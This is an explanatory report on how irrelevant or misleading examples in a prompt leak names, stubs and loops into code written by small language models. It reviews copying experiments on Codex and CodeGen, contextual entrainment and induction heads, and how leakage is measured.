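# How irrelevant examples in a prompt leak into the output of small language models

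## What an in-context example is and how its contents can leak

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input, the prompt, into tokens (words, parts of words, and punctuation marks) and uses all of them to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats this process on the longer text until the output is complete.

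Users often put a worked example in the prompt to show the model what to do, such as a solved exercise before an unsolved one, or an existing function before a request for a new one. Such an in-context example does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot prompting, which uses no examples, from one-shot prompting, which uses one, and few-shot prompting, which uses several. For code, an automatic search often supplies the examples. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a typical system that retrieves the five solved problems or code snippets that look most similar to each request and combines them with the request in a single prompt, without checking whether they are useful.

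The example and the task therefore share one context, and a heading between them only adds more tokens. Most current models are built from transformer blocks. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that adding context has the same effect within a block as leaving it out and slightly changing some of the weights for that one computation. This equivalence does not separate the useful parts of an example (the format, the general approach) from accidental ones, such as an arbitrary variable name.

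A distractor is material in the prompt that the task does not need and that may mislead the model. Leakage occurs when the output contains names, lines, structure or steps that come from a distractor and not from the task.

### Unrelated, related and wrong distractors

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Llama See, Llama Do* that "irrelevant" is too broad a word for this material. If the question is which continent Greece is in, neither "Messi is a football player" nor "Japan is in Asia" answers it, but only the second puts a competing continent in the prompt. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides the material more finely and illustrates the categories by placing different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and recording how the logit of "Berlin" changes. The table shows the three cases that matter most here, with invented programming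 counterparts in the last column.

| Kind of distractor | Sentence before the query | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Counterpart before a request to count even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | A function that opens a file |
| Related but different | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | A function that finds the largest number in a list |
| Wrong | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | A function named `count_even` that counts odd numbers |

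For comparison, a sentence that gave the right answer raised the logit by 4.8, and the word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. These values come from one query, so their signs matter more than their sizes. The related sentence probably helped because it shows what kind of answer the query needs. Niu and colleagues found the same effect with an ambiguous prompt, "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue with "love" or "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia came before the prompt, the top continuations changed to Spanish.

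*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less accurate and reasoned for longer as distractors became more similar to the question. A similar example may help by showing the form of the answer, or it may hurt by suggesting a plausible but wrong approach. Grouping both kinds together as "irrelevant" will average a benefit with a harm.

### A counting example

The following case is invented. Suppose the prompt contains this function, which finds the largest number in a list:

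```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The task is to write a function that counts the even numbers in a list. A clean answer would be:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by two, so the condition holds only for even numbers. For the list 3, 8, 5, 2, the function returns 2.

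Now suppose that the model writes this:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            best += 1
    return best
```

The identifier `best` (an identifier is the name a programmer gives a variable, function or class) leaked from the example and makes no sense for a count. This leakage is harmless because the variable's name doesn't affect the result, and the function still returns 2. At most, the name may confuse a human reader.

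A third possible answer keeps the sensible name and takes over the comparison:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > count:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Here the leak has changed the control flow, the order in which a program's statements run, as set by its loops, branches and returns. The function now checks whether each number exceeds the count so far instead of whether it is even, and for 3, 8, 5, 2 it returns 3. This is harmful leakage. It is also easy to overlook, because the faulty function returns the correct answer, 2, for the list 2, 4 and would pass a test suite containing only that list.

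The line `for n in numbers:` appears in the example and in all three answers, including the clean one. Most programmers would write it without seeing an example, so its presence is not evidence of leakage. Nobody can tell from a single output where a line came from, so the measurements below all depend on a comparison.

### How to measure leakage

The most direct way to measure leakage is to put an unusual line or name into the distractor as a marker, run the same tasks with and without the distractor, and count how often the marker appears in the output. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) did this with two code models, Codex and CodeGen, in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. For Codex, the rate averaged 81% with the distractor and 4.5% without it. Only the excess over the 4.5% baseline counts as leakage.

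The same comparison works one token at a time, before the model has written anything. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which for the invented case reads:

log P(`best` | example and task) − log P(`best` | task alone)

A positive value means that the example has made `best` more likely as the next token. Niu and colleagues use the term contextual entrainment for a rise in a token's probability that occurs merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt. If the probability of `best` rose from 0.1% to 1%, the difference in natural logarithms would be about 2.3, a large effect by this measure, but the model would still write something else 99 times in 100. Entrainment makes leakage more likely, but whether anything leaks also depends on how probable the competing tokens are.

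Markers reveal copying only of the parts the experimenter marked. Measuring the similarity between the program in the prompt and the program in the output can also reveal copying of other parts. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used this method to look for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a solution shown in the prompt instead of working out a new one. Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts at a task, scored the overlap between 0 and 1, and treated pairs above 0.95 as near-identical. The control was a set of retries in which the model did not see its earlier program.

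Text similarity has a blind side, which research on student plagiarism has mapped. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, use a scale of six levels of disguise:

1. changed layout and comments
2. renamed identifiers
3. reordered or altered declarations
4. reorganised functions
5. loops and conditions replaced by equivalent ones
6. rewritten decision logic

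Every detection method tested did worse from the fourth level on. This probably applies to models too, although they aren't trying to hide copying as a student might. Text matching would then be most likely to miss leakage in which the model has copied a structure and reworded it.

Some measures instead compare syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of a program nest inside one another. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) removes the outermost nodes, which hold the identifiers, before comparing the trees. This makes the clean counting function and the one with `best` identical. The measure therefore cannot detect a leaked name, but combined with a count of names it can show an experimenter which layer of the example has leaked. Similarity scores can also overstate leakage, because short programs resemble each other anyway.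 CrystalBLEU, one of the measures in Ebrahim and Joy's comparison, addresses this by discarding the most common short runs of tokens, so that stock phrases such as loop headers don't inflate the score.

### What a change in pass@1 can and cannot show

None of these measures says whether the program works. For that, researchers run it against tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and scored models on it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

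pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance of drawing k failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of programs that pass, and the score of a model is the average over all problems.

Papers do not always define pass@1 the same way. Verma counts a task as solved if the first attempt or any of up to eight retries passes, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues call pass@k with a larger k. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

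A distractor's harm is the fall in pass@1 when it is added to the prompt. This fall can understate or overstate leakage. It misses harmless leaks, so a model that wrote `best` in all its counting functions would keep a perfect score. Jones and Steinhardt found harmless leaks in practice, with 3 to 11% of all Codex outputs being correct solutions that contained a loop copied from a faulty example. Pass@1 can also fall without leakage, because the example may disrupt the model's computation without any of its text appearing in the answer.

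Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, observe that in ordinary tests a model that copies the pattern of a nearby example often gives the same answer as one that applies the rule. To explain copying, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, use a prompt that maps New York to 2 and Lyon to 1, then asks for Florida. The rule is to count vowels, so the correct answer is 3, and a model that writes 2 or 1 has apparently copied. If the prompt asked for Paris instead, 2 would be correct whether the model counted the vowels or repeated the number next to New York.

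Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that also appears among the examples' answers. This definition is sensible for finding harm, but it leaves out copied answers that happen to be right. It may also include some ordinary miscounts, because there are few small numbers and a miscount can match an example's answer by chance. Yang and colleagues take the more demanding approach of constructing tasks in which copying and rule-following must give different answers.

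Measuring similarity alone is no better than measuring accuracy alone. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on textual similarity to the reference solution than correct ones. To learn both whether an example leaked and whether the leak mattered, researchers have to trace the copied material and run the tests.

### Hallucination and contaminated training data

Leakage overlaps with hallucination, the production of content that the task does not support. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counts unfaithfulness to the task's requirements as a form of hallucination, which would include the leaked comparison in the counting example. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) limit the term to code that refers to something that does not exist or cannot hold, such as an invented software package. They treat a bug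 in a program built from real parts as an ordinary error. Their rule of thumb is that a fault is an ordinary error if a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing the things it depends on, so the leaked comparison would be an ordinary error. Returning the whole of `largest` under the name `count_even` would come close to what they call task substitution, in which a model solves a different problem without flagging the change.

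A narrower definition of leakage, limited to content that has a source in the prompt, is more useful here because leaked and invented content have different remedies. Checking a registry of real packages will expose an invented package, while removing the source of leaked content from the prompt should stop the leak.

"Leakage" has a second, older meaning in machine learning, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 96% of the HumanEval problems together with their reference solutions. These problems were absent from the input, so they must have come from training, whereas a name that leaks from an in-context example is present in the input and should appear less often when the example is removed. Training-data leakage can make a distractor appear less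 harmful than it is on fresh problems, because a model that has memorised the solutions to a benchmark may recite them whatever else the prompt contains.

### Why small models are the case of interest

A model's size is the number of its weights, or parameters. Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026), in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, note that a model with 175 billion parameters takes up more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, while one with a few billion runs on a laptop or a phone. "Small" has no fixed meaning. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of models inside a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters, while this report uses about 10 billion. The claim that models below this limit copy more than larger ones needs testing.

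Small models store fewer facts, so developers retrieve text or solved examples and add them to the prompt. As a result, smaller models often have more retrieved material in their prompts than larger ones do. Developers can instead add a hint, which gives guidance in words or pseudocode without a finished program. For the counting task, the hint might be "go through the list and count the numbers that divide evenly by two", which contains neither `best` nor a comparison with the largest number so far.

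Adding worked examples to a prompt can make small models less accurate. Alkiek and colleagues gave five small models questions from medical board examinations. Adding textbook passages raised mean accuracy by 3.9 points, while adding the same five worked examples to every question lowered it. GPT-5, a much larger model, had written the examples. Leakage could explain the loss, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the models copied anything from the examples.

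## Lines, names and loops copied from an unrelated function

Jones and Steinhardt based their marker experiments on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people answer the same question differently when the wording changes (framing) and that an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand pulls their estimates towards it (anchoring). In the programming version of the framing experiment, an unrelated function comes before the task, while in the anchoring version, the function before the task resembles the right answer but is wrong.

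They tested two models, Codex from OpenAI and CodeGen from Salesforce. OpenAI did not publish the size of the Codex version they used, but it probably has about 12 billion parameters. CodeGen has 6.2 billion, so it is the only small one. Both had learned to predict the next token, first in ordinary text and then in public code from GitHub. Neither had instruction training, a further stage in which a model learns from requests paired with good answers.

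Jones and Steinhardt used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Each prompt therefore yields one program, and pass@1 here is the share of HumanEval problems that the model solved on that one attempt. Greedy decoding also means that a copied token with a probability of 51% always appears, while one with a probability of 40% never appears if another token is more probable.

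### An unrelated stub before the task

A HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a docstring, which describes what the function should do. For the framing experiment, Jones and Steinhardt picked another problem at random, put it before the task and gave it a stub, a single placeholder line where the solution should be. Their own illustration looks like this:

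```python
def sum(x, y):
    """Returns the sum of x and y"""
    print('Hello world')

def concatenate(s):
    """Returns the concatenation of all strings in s"""
```

Codex completed `concatenate` with `print('Hello world')`. Without the first function, it wrote a correct solution.

The experiment tested five stubs. Two of them, `raise NotImplementedError` and `assert False`, stop the program with an error, and `pass` does nothing. Without the unrelated function, Codex solved 32.9% of the problems and CodeGen 25.6%. The table gives the results with the function, and the figures in brackets show how often the models wrote the same line without it.

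| Stub line | Codex: pass@1 | Codex: outputs with the line | CodeGen: pass@1 | CodeGen: outputs with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% (1.4%) | 1.5% | 79.3% (0.0%) |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% (9.7%) | 2.1% | 78.7% (0.0%) |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% (0.0%) | 4.2% | 72.6% (0.1%) |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% (11.5%) | 3.6% | 64.6% (0.0%) |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% (0.0%) | 11.0% | 58.2% (0.0%) |

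On average, Codex copied the stub in 81% of its outputs and CodeGen in 70.7%. The most damaging stub reduced the number of problems Codex solved from 54 of 164 to about four. Of the five counts, the one for `return False` is the least reliable measure of copying because some correct solutions need that line, but Codex also wrote it where the first line of the function specified a different type of result.

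The same figures allow a rough check on whether the copied stubs account for the whole loss. With `raise NotImplementedError`, Codex left the stub out of 8.3% of its outputs, and 2.4% of all its outputs passed. At most 29% of its stub-free programs can therefore have worked, which is not far from its normal rate. CodeGen left the stub out of 20.7% of its outputs, but only 1.5% of all its outputs passed, so at most about 7% of its stub-free programs worked, against 25.6% normally. Either the unrelated function also harmed CodeGen's output in some other way, or CodeGen left the stub out mainly on problems it couldn't solve anyway, and these percentages can't show which.

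### A similar but wrong function

For the anchoring experiment, Jones and Steinhardt took the first line of the task's own function, removed the docstring, added the first few lines of the correct solution and finished with lines that made the function wrong. In one version, the wrong ending prints every input:

```python
for var in [var1, var2]:
    print(var)
```

In the other, it joins the inputs together as text, stores the result as `tmp` and ends with `return tmp`. The prompt then gave the real task and the same opening lines of the correct solution, and the model had to write the rest. The number of opening lines ranged from zero to eight. Each setting excluded problems whose solutions were too short, leaving 127 problems with one opening line and 47 with eight.

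This distractor has the task's name, its inputs and part of its solution, so it belongs with the wrong distractors, not the unrelated ones. The table gives some results for the printing version.

| Model | Opening lines given | Outputs with `for var in` | Outputs with `print(var)` | Wrong function copied whole | pass@1 with the wrong function | pass@1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 | 12.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
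| Codex | 1 | 60.6% | 44.9% | 39.4% | 29.9% | 47.2% |
| Codex | 4 | 32.3% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 60.6% |
| Codex | 8 | 31.9% | 29.8% | 14.9% | 57.4% | 70.2% |
| CodeGen | 0 | 11.0% | 10.4% | 7.9% | 22.0% | 25.5% |
| CodeGen | 1 | 55.9% | 49.6% | 40.2% | 20.5% | 32.9% |
| CodeGen | 4 | 44.4% | 42.4% | 29.3% | 35.4% | 53.8% |
| CodeGen | 8 | 63.8% | 63.8% | 55.3% | 25.5% | 46.7% |

Given at least one opening line, Codex wrote the loop `for var in` in 32–61% of its outputs and CodeGen in 39–64%. The other version gave similar results. With at least one opening line, `return tmp` appeared in 26–45% of Codex's outputs and 39–79% of CodeGen's. Whole copies were rarer, at 6–12% for Codex and 9–12% for CodeGen. Jones and Steinhardt don't report how often these lines appear without the wrong function. This omission matters little for `for var in [...]` followed by `print(var)`, which hardly any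 HumanEval solution would need, but it matters more for `return tmp`, which programmers sometimes write unprompted.

With no opening lines, the wrong function did Codex no harm at all: it solved 34.1% of the problems with it and 32.9% without. Copying jumped only when the end of the prompt repeated lines from the wrong function. At that point the model had already seen the same lines once, followed by `for var in`, and the most obvious prediction was that the same thing would follow again. (Some of the jump may come from the change in the set of problems.)

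In the framing experiment, by contrast, an unrelated stub nearly wiped out Codex's accuracy without any shared lines of code. The difference is likely due to layout. The unrelated function consisted of a first line, a docstring and a stub, and the prompt ended right after the task's docstring, where the stub would come next if the pattern were repeated. The wrong function had no docstring, so nothing in it lined up with the end of the prompt until Jones and Steinhardt added the opening lines. If this is right, matching position in the text contributed more to copying than similar subject matter did.

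### A correct solution mixed with a copied loop

Many of the affected outputs mixed copied material with other code. With one opening line, 60.6% of Codex's programs contained the loop and 39.4% reproduced the wrong function and nothing else, so about a fifth of all its programs had the loop inside other code.

Jones and Steinhardt print one such case. The task, `common`, is to return the sorted elements that two lists share. The prompt began with this wrong function:

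```python
def common(l1, l2):
    ret = set()
    for e1 in l1:
        for var in [l1, l2]:
            print(var)
```

Then came the real task with its docstring and the first two lines of the solution. Codex wrote the last four lines of the following program:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    ret = set()
    for e1 in l1:
        # Codex's continuation starts here
        for var in [l1, l2]:
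            if e1 in var:
                ret.add(e1)
    return sorted(ret)
```

The correct solution replaces the copied loop and the condition under it with `for e2 in l2:` and `if e1 == e2:`. The rest of Codex's code is right. Codex dropped the pointless `print(var)`, tested for membership, collected the matches and sorted them.

The copied loop still breaks the function. It takes `e1` from the first list and begins by checking whether `e1` is in that list, which is always true, so every element of the first list ends up in the result. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the correct answer is [2, 3], but this program returns [2, 3, 5, 8]. It would pass a test only if the second list contained everything in the first.

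This is the same kind of fault as the leaked comparison in the counting example, and a reviewer could easily miss it. The faulty `common` runs without an error, has sensible names apart from `var`, and returns a sorted list of plausible elements, whereas `raise NotImplementedError` makes it obvious that a function is unfinished.

### What happened when the names differed

In the anchoring prompts, the wrong function and the function to complete had the same name, and that alone might have led the model to write the same code twice. Jones and Steinhardt therefore ran a control with Codex in which they numbered the names, so that `common` became `common1` for the wrong function and `common2` for the function to complete.

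They describe the results as "nearly identical" and conclude that the shared name was not responsible. Their figures support that conclusion, but the results differ somewhat more than "nearly identical" suggests. In the printing version, whole copies became more frequent at every number of opening lines, rising from 7.3% to 20.6% with none and from 39.4% to 48.0% with one. The loop also appeared more often. With no opening lines, it was in 27.5% of outputs instead of 12.8%. Accuracy mostly fell by a few points.

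Giving the functions different names did not prevent the copying, so the shared name was not the cause. The numbering may even have encouraged it, since programmers write `common1` and `common2` for two versions of nearly the same code. The published results include no control with two unrelated names, which would have tested this.

### Copying as a reasonable continuation

Both models had learned to continue files, and a file whose first function is an unfinished stub may well contain more stubs. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that functions on GitHub may tend to consist of `pass` if the function before does. They add that their method exposes systematic errors whichever completion one counts as correct. That is a fair warning to users, who wanted a working function and got a stub, but it leaves open whether irrelevant material confused the models or they were predicting the rest of the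 file fairly well.

An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues favours the second explanation. For 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Before each task they placed three other problems with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the code above had bugs helped only a little.

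The functions came from other tasks in both conditions, so irrelevance cannot explain the difference. Correct examples also improved Codex's code compared with no examples, even though they solved other tasks. The quality of the preceding code carried over into the output. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help the user. They thought it unlikely that the buggy code had hurt performance just by being unfamiliar input, because such bugs are common on GitHub.

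The gap between the two conditions grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) treats this as unwanted imitation. Larger models wrote more correct code in every condition, but they were also better at predicting that buggy code would follow buggy code.

Evidence from real files supports the same conclusion. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) removed the bodies of 100,000 Python functions from GitHub and had CodeGen models of 350 million to 16 billion parameters rewrite them from the preceding code. They then used an automatic checker to find faults such as unused variables and undefined names, discounting any already in the file. If the preceding code contained a given type of fault, the model's own code was 7 to 200 times as likely to contain it, depending on the type. This is a correlation, since nobody planted the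 faults, and some projects may simply be more prone to certain faults than others. But the result is also what we would expect if the models imitated the preceding code.

A conflicting name can have the same effect as a conflicting function. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for simple arithmetic functions but gave them misleading names, such as `product_plus_2` for a function that should return the sum of its inputs. Accuracy fell from 100% to less than 5%, and in 52–80% of cases Codex wrote the function that the name described. Names on GitHub usually describe what functions do, so code that matched the name was likely, even though the prompt asked for something else.

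The copying is still real, but this limits what we can conclude from the 81%. The framing experiment measured what two text predictors did after an unfinished function, and did not test an unrelated function that was finished and correct. Contextual entrainment, which Niu and colleagues found even for random tokens, would add to copying whether or not the function was finished and correct.

### Tests on newer models

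Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment using the instruction-trained code models of 2025 or 2026. These models learn to treat the prompt as a request, which should reduce a stub's influence on their output, but the size of the reduction is unknown. The available studies each differ from the original experiments in an important way.

In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang (2023) ran the closest test on chat models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Vicuna-1.5 on 1,208 programming questions about 18 Java APIs, the ready-made functions that a library offers to programmers. In one condition, the prompt also contained a worked answer about an unrelated API. The models then gave more valid answers, as Zhong and Wang had hoped, since the example showed the expected format. But most also misused the APIs slightly more often, for example by failing to close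 a file.

This looks nothing like the collapse of Codex and CodeGen. But the example was a complete answer that Zhong and Wang had written and checked by hand, so a model that imitated it would still have produced real code. The rise in misuse is also hard to interpret, because a model that writes more valid programs has more chances to misuse an API. Zhong and Wang did not measure whether any lines of the example reappeared in the output.

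In a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *The Impact of Adversarial In-Context Examples on Code Generation Models*, Mazurava (2026) inserted short misleading comments into prompts for CodeGen, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and other models. The tasks came from an extended version of HumanEval and from ClassEval, which requires whole classes. The comments made the generated code less correct, especially in tasks that required a single function. The effect was less consistent for whole classes, although comments that encouraged the model to follow examples still did harm. These results support the general claim that a little misleading text can hurt open code models. However, the prompts contained no unrelated function, so the results don't show whether the models would copy a stub or a loop from one.

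*Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-trained model, scored 18.1 on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference solution, without retrieved code and 14.4 with about 4,000 tokens of it in the prompt. The test used only cases in which the retrieved code was misleading, meaning that it had already made the reference solution less likely. Some loss was therefore almost guaranteed, and the result is little help in estimating how often retrieved code does harm. The lower score also does not show that the model's output became more similar to the misleading code.

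Anyone who repeats the framing experiment on current small models will need a careful baseline, because these models may write stubs even when the prompt contains none. In *Decalage* (2026), small models wrote programs from a text description of the requirements, with no stub to copy, and 27.8% of the functions they produced were stubs. Most of these were empty, and others had a comment such as "in a real implementation" in place of the logic. Without a distractor, Codex wrote `pass` in 9.7% of its outputs and the error-raising stubs in almost none.

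## Why words in the context become more likely in the output

Codex wrote its copied stubs and loops one token at a time, so the copying depended on the probability of each token. Two effects raise that probability for tokens already in the prompt. When a word or line recurs, induction makes the model repeat whatever followed it last time. Contextual entrainment makes a token more likely simply because it appeared in the prompt, even if the text before it doesn't recur.

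### Induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head gives a weight to every earlier position, collects information mainly from those with high weights, and adds it to the calculation of the next token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that together complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A now occurs again, the pair makes B more likely. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses these records to find B, the token that came after A, and raises its logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head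 promotes "sat". If the model outputs "sat", the head then promotes "on", and so on through the sentence.

The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens. By switching heads off in small models with only attention layers, they showed that induction heads are responsible for most of those models' learning from context. Their evidence for large models was only correlational. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters and found that removing the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed learning from examples more than removing random heads did. However, adding copying exercises to the training text increased induction activity without reliably improving the models' few-shot results, so strong induction activity does not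 prove that a model's answers depend on it.

Induction is consistent with Jones and Steinhardt's anchoring experiment, in which copying rose sharply once the prompt repeated lines from the wrong function. Literal repetition less readily explains looser copying, in which a model keeps the idea of an example but changes the wording.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that may do this. It studied four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, disabling token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left its translation of word lists intact, while disabling concept heads damaged translation but not exact copying. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9B, one of the other models.

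Feucht and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B copy a Python loop that collected every second item of a list. With 32 token heads disabled, the model kept the names `foo` and `bar` but started to rewrite the loop as a more compact list comprehension. This is a single case, but it shows how a model could reuse the content of a worked example in a way that text matching would miss.

### Entrainment without a trigger

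Niu and colleagues built their test of contextual entrainment from LRE, a dataset of more than 10,000 facts, each with a source, a relation and a target (Canada, capital, Ottawa). They selected 15 relations, put a short context before each query and recorded the probabilities of the correct answer token and the distracting token from the context. The table gives examples of three kinds of context for the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities over all the relations.

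| Context | Example | Distracting token, without and with context | Correct token, without and with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Unrelated | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random token | "Promotion" | 0.034% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The other models were GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. The distracting token became more likely in every model and every kind of context. Niu and colleagues report a 10- to 100-fold increase, and the averages for unrelated and random contexts fall in that range for all five models. Related tokens started with a higher probability and increased less, about sixfold in Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of random tokens still rose about a hundredfold in the instruction-trained model,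 so instruction training did not prevent the effect.

The random tokens are the best evidence that entrainment differs from induction. "Promotion" stands alone at the start of the prompt, and no earlier phrase recurs just before the answer to trigger induction. But a related context sentence often shares wording with the query, so induction can add to the effect. Entrainment can also be weak in absolute terms, since the average random token had a probability of about 1 in 280 even after a tenfold rise.

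A fourth kind of context was counterfactual. Before a query about Greece, for example, the prompt contained "Japan is in Africa" instead of "Japan is in Asia". The false statements raised the probability of their own target (here, "Africa") more than the true ones did (here, "Asia"), so meaning affects the size of the effect even though entrainment also occurs with meaningless input. Neither statement is about Greece, so this differs from a context that gives a wrong answer to the query itself. The experiment used only factual claims, not code, so it doesn't establish that a buggy function leaks more than a correct one.

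### From a higher probability to a leaked name

Whether a rise in log-probability, the measure of entrainment given earlier, changes the output depends on the competing tokens, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model is about to name the counter in a counting function. Without an example in the prompt, it gives `count` a probability of 0.40, `result` 0.05 and `best` 0.0001, with the rest going to other names. Now an example containing `result` makes that name ten times likelier relative to all the others. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the new value for `result` is

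(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34

The probability of `count` falls to 0.28. With greedy decoding, a model that always wrote `count` would now always write `result`. If the example had contained `best` instead, the same tenfold push would have raised that name's probability to only about 0.001, and the model would still have written `count`. The outcome depends on how close the name already was to being chosen, even though the log-probability rises more for `best` (by 2.3) than for `result` (by 1.9).

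This arithmetic suggests that identifiers should leak easily, though Niu and colleagues did not measure this. Many names would suit a counter, so no single name is much more likely than the rest, and a moderate boost to one can make it the most likely. Other tokens are harder to displace. If the task gives `%` a probability of 0.98 and `>` only 0.01, multiplying the odds of `>` by ten raises its probability to about 0.09, and `%` is still far more likely.

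A leaked name is also likely to be repeated. Once the model has written `result = 0`, later lines have to use `result` too for the function to work. If a name consists of several tokens, entrainment may only need to supply the first, because induction can then supply the rest.

### When a distracting sentence helps

In the table above, the related context raised the probability of both the correct answer and the distracting token. Both can rise because other continuations, such as "love" and "football" in the example about Argentina's language, become less likely. A worked example could similarly raise the probability of both a correct program and the example's own variable names.

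The averages hide large differences between relations. For questions about a country's currency, a related fact raised the probability of the correct answer from 19% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, while an unrelated one left it almost unchanged. For a country's language, related and unrelated facts both raised the probability from 23% to 56%, while a random token lowered it slightly, so any factual statement seems to have helped, whatever its subject. For questions about which continent a landmark is on, a related fact lowered the probability of the correct answer from 36% to 28%. The context had just mentioned a wrong continent, and there are few to choose from.

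### Whole sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* extends the measurement from single tokens to whole sentences, because models write sentences and programs. For each of 26 models from seven families, it measures the log-probability of the model writing the context sentence as its response, with and without that sentence in the prompt, and averages the change over the sentence's tokens.

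For six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the log-probability per token rose by an average of 2.02 nats. That makes each token about 7.5 times as likely, and a six-token sentence about 180,000 times as likely. Part of this rise probably comes from induction. Each token is scored given the earlier tokens of the sentence, so from the second token on, the model is continuing a phrase that already appeared in its context.

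The context also changed the answers the models generated freely. The table shows the percentage of LRE questions they answered correctly with no context, with a true statement about a different subject, and with a false statement about the question's subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in.

| Model | No context | True statement, different subject | False statement, same subject |
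|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

False statements usually lowered accuracy more than true ones, except in the base version of Gemma. Instruction training greatly reduced the loss, and removed most of it when the statements were true. This supports the expectation that current code models would copy an unrelated stub less often than Codex and CodeGen did, though questions about facts are weak evidence about programming. The scoring checked whether the response contained the expected answer, so a wrong answer wasn't necessarily copied from the prompt.

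The same study found that an opinion in the prompt could also change the position the models took on a different question, and that the change was larger when the two positions conflicted. The questions came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes.

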